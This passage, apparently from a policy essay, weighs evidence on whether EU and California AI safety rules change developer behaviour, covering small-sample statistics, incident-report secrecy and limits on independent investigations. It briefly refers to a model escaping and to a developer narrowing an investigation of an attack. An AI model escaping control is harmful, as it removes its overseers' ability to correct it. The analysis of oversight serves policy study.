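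Readers who prefer different percentages can substitute their own, provided they do so before the results arrive. The percentages show how much some checks matter compared with others. Bloomberg has already reported that the Commission is preparing cases against both companies, so a formal case in January should barely change anyone's mind. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

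California's first summary will probably also be uninformative. Even the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's reporting threshold, so the total would probably be zero even if every company obeyed the law. Comparing reports between states would be more useful. Arnold and Llerena note that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, so once all three collect reports, a developer that reports an incident to one state but not another should have to explain why.

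An AI Office evaluation that led a developer to change a model would be the strongest evidence in the table that the rules are working, with a ratio of 8. The lack of one would be weak evidence that they aren't, because a regulator with 36 people may need more than a year to finish an evaluation.

Suppose that in 2027 the evidence on testing before internal use is good, incident reports cover few of the known cases, and no official evaluation leads to a change. An observer who starts from even odds that the rules are working, and treats the three results as independent, multiplies the odds by 3.3 for the testing, 0.65 for the incident reports and 0.63 for the evaluations. The result is a probability of about 58%, close to where the observer started. The January, March and September checks all depend partly on how active the AI Office is, so an observer should not multiply their ratios as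 if they were independent.

The July check on testing before internal use is worth repeating six months later. Such testing takes time for every model, so it is the practice companies are most likely to drop once public attention moves elsewhere. Companies that publish a training-data summary in August have little reason to take it down, as with the German privacy policies.

### Too few companies for statistics

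The strictest duties apply to perhaps four to ten companies, too few for most of the methods that researchers used on websites and YouTube channels. If four of eight companies signed the EU code and four of the eight improved, the improvers would be exactly the four signatories by chance one time in 70. At least three of the four improvers would be signatories by chance 17 times in 70, or 24% of the time. If two of only four companies signed and two improved, even a perfect match would happen by chance one time in six, so no result could meet the usual 5% standard.

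These calculations are also too generous, because companies chose whether to sign. Several remedies help a little:

- Counting model releases instead of companies gives more observations. A company that releases five models a year provides five chances to see whether testing came first, though the five will resemble one another.
- SB 53's heaviest duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue, so developers just below that line could serve as a comparison group. There may be only one or two of them.
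- The AI Office could choose by lottery which model reports to check closely each quarter, as Norway's authority did with importers. Over two years a lottery among ten companies would produce 80 company-quarters.
- Ordinary duties, such as copyright policies and training-data summaries, cover more companies. The Commission sent copyright questions to more than 30.

A single case can also be persuasive without statistics. TikTok suspended its rewards programme two days after the Commission threatened to suspend it, which would have been very unlikely if the DSA had been merely symbolic for that product. A few well-dated cases like this from the AI Office would be better evidence than an average over eight companies, though they would show only that the rule can change behaviour, not how often it does.

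### What secrecy hides

The best indicators in the list depend on documents that outsiders can't see, such as California's incident reports and companies' replies to the AI Office. Even legislators can't see much. In August, seven months after SB 53 took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

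There are good reasons for secrecy, since a full account of how a model escaped could help an attacker. Arnold and Llerena propose letting companies anonymise and combine their reports, and replacing some urgent reports with periodic ones, which would also give companies less reason to rush assessments before a release. They also want governments to share their findings. The AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU that sign an agreement.

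Combining reports does little to keep each company's figures confidential when there are few companies. If only two developers report incidents and the state publishes a total of 30, each can subtract its own figure to learn the other's. Publishing ranges or waiting a year would reduce the problem. Regulators could also publish figures about their own work that reveal nothing about any company, such as how many requests they sent and what share received a full answer.

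Another way around secrecy is to specify in advance which results an assessor will report. An assessor with access to confidential files can then report whether testing ended before internal use, yes or no, without publishing the evidence. The value of this check depends on who chooses the questions. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregular behaviour as early as May. They also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded, according to Mission Local. A yes-or-no check on those terms would leave out the most important answers, so the regulator would have to set the questions and have the legal power to require answers.
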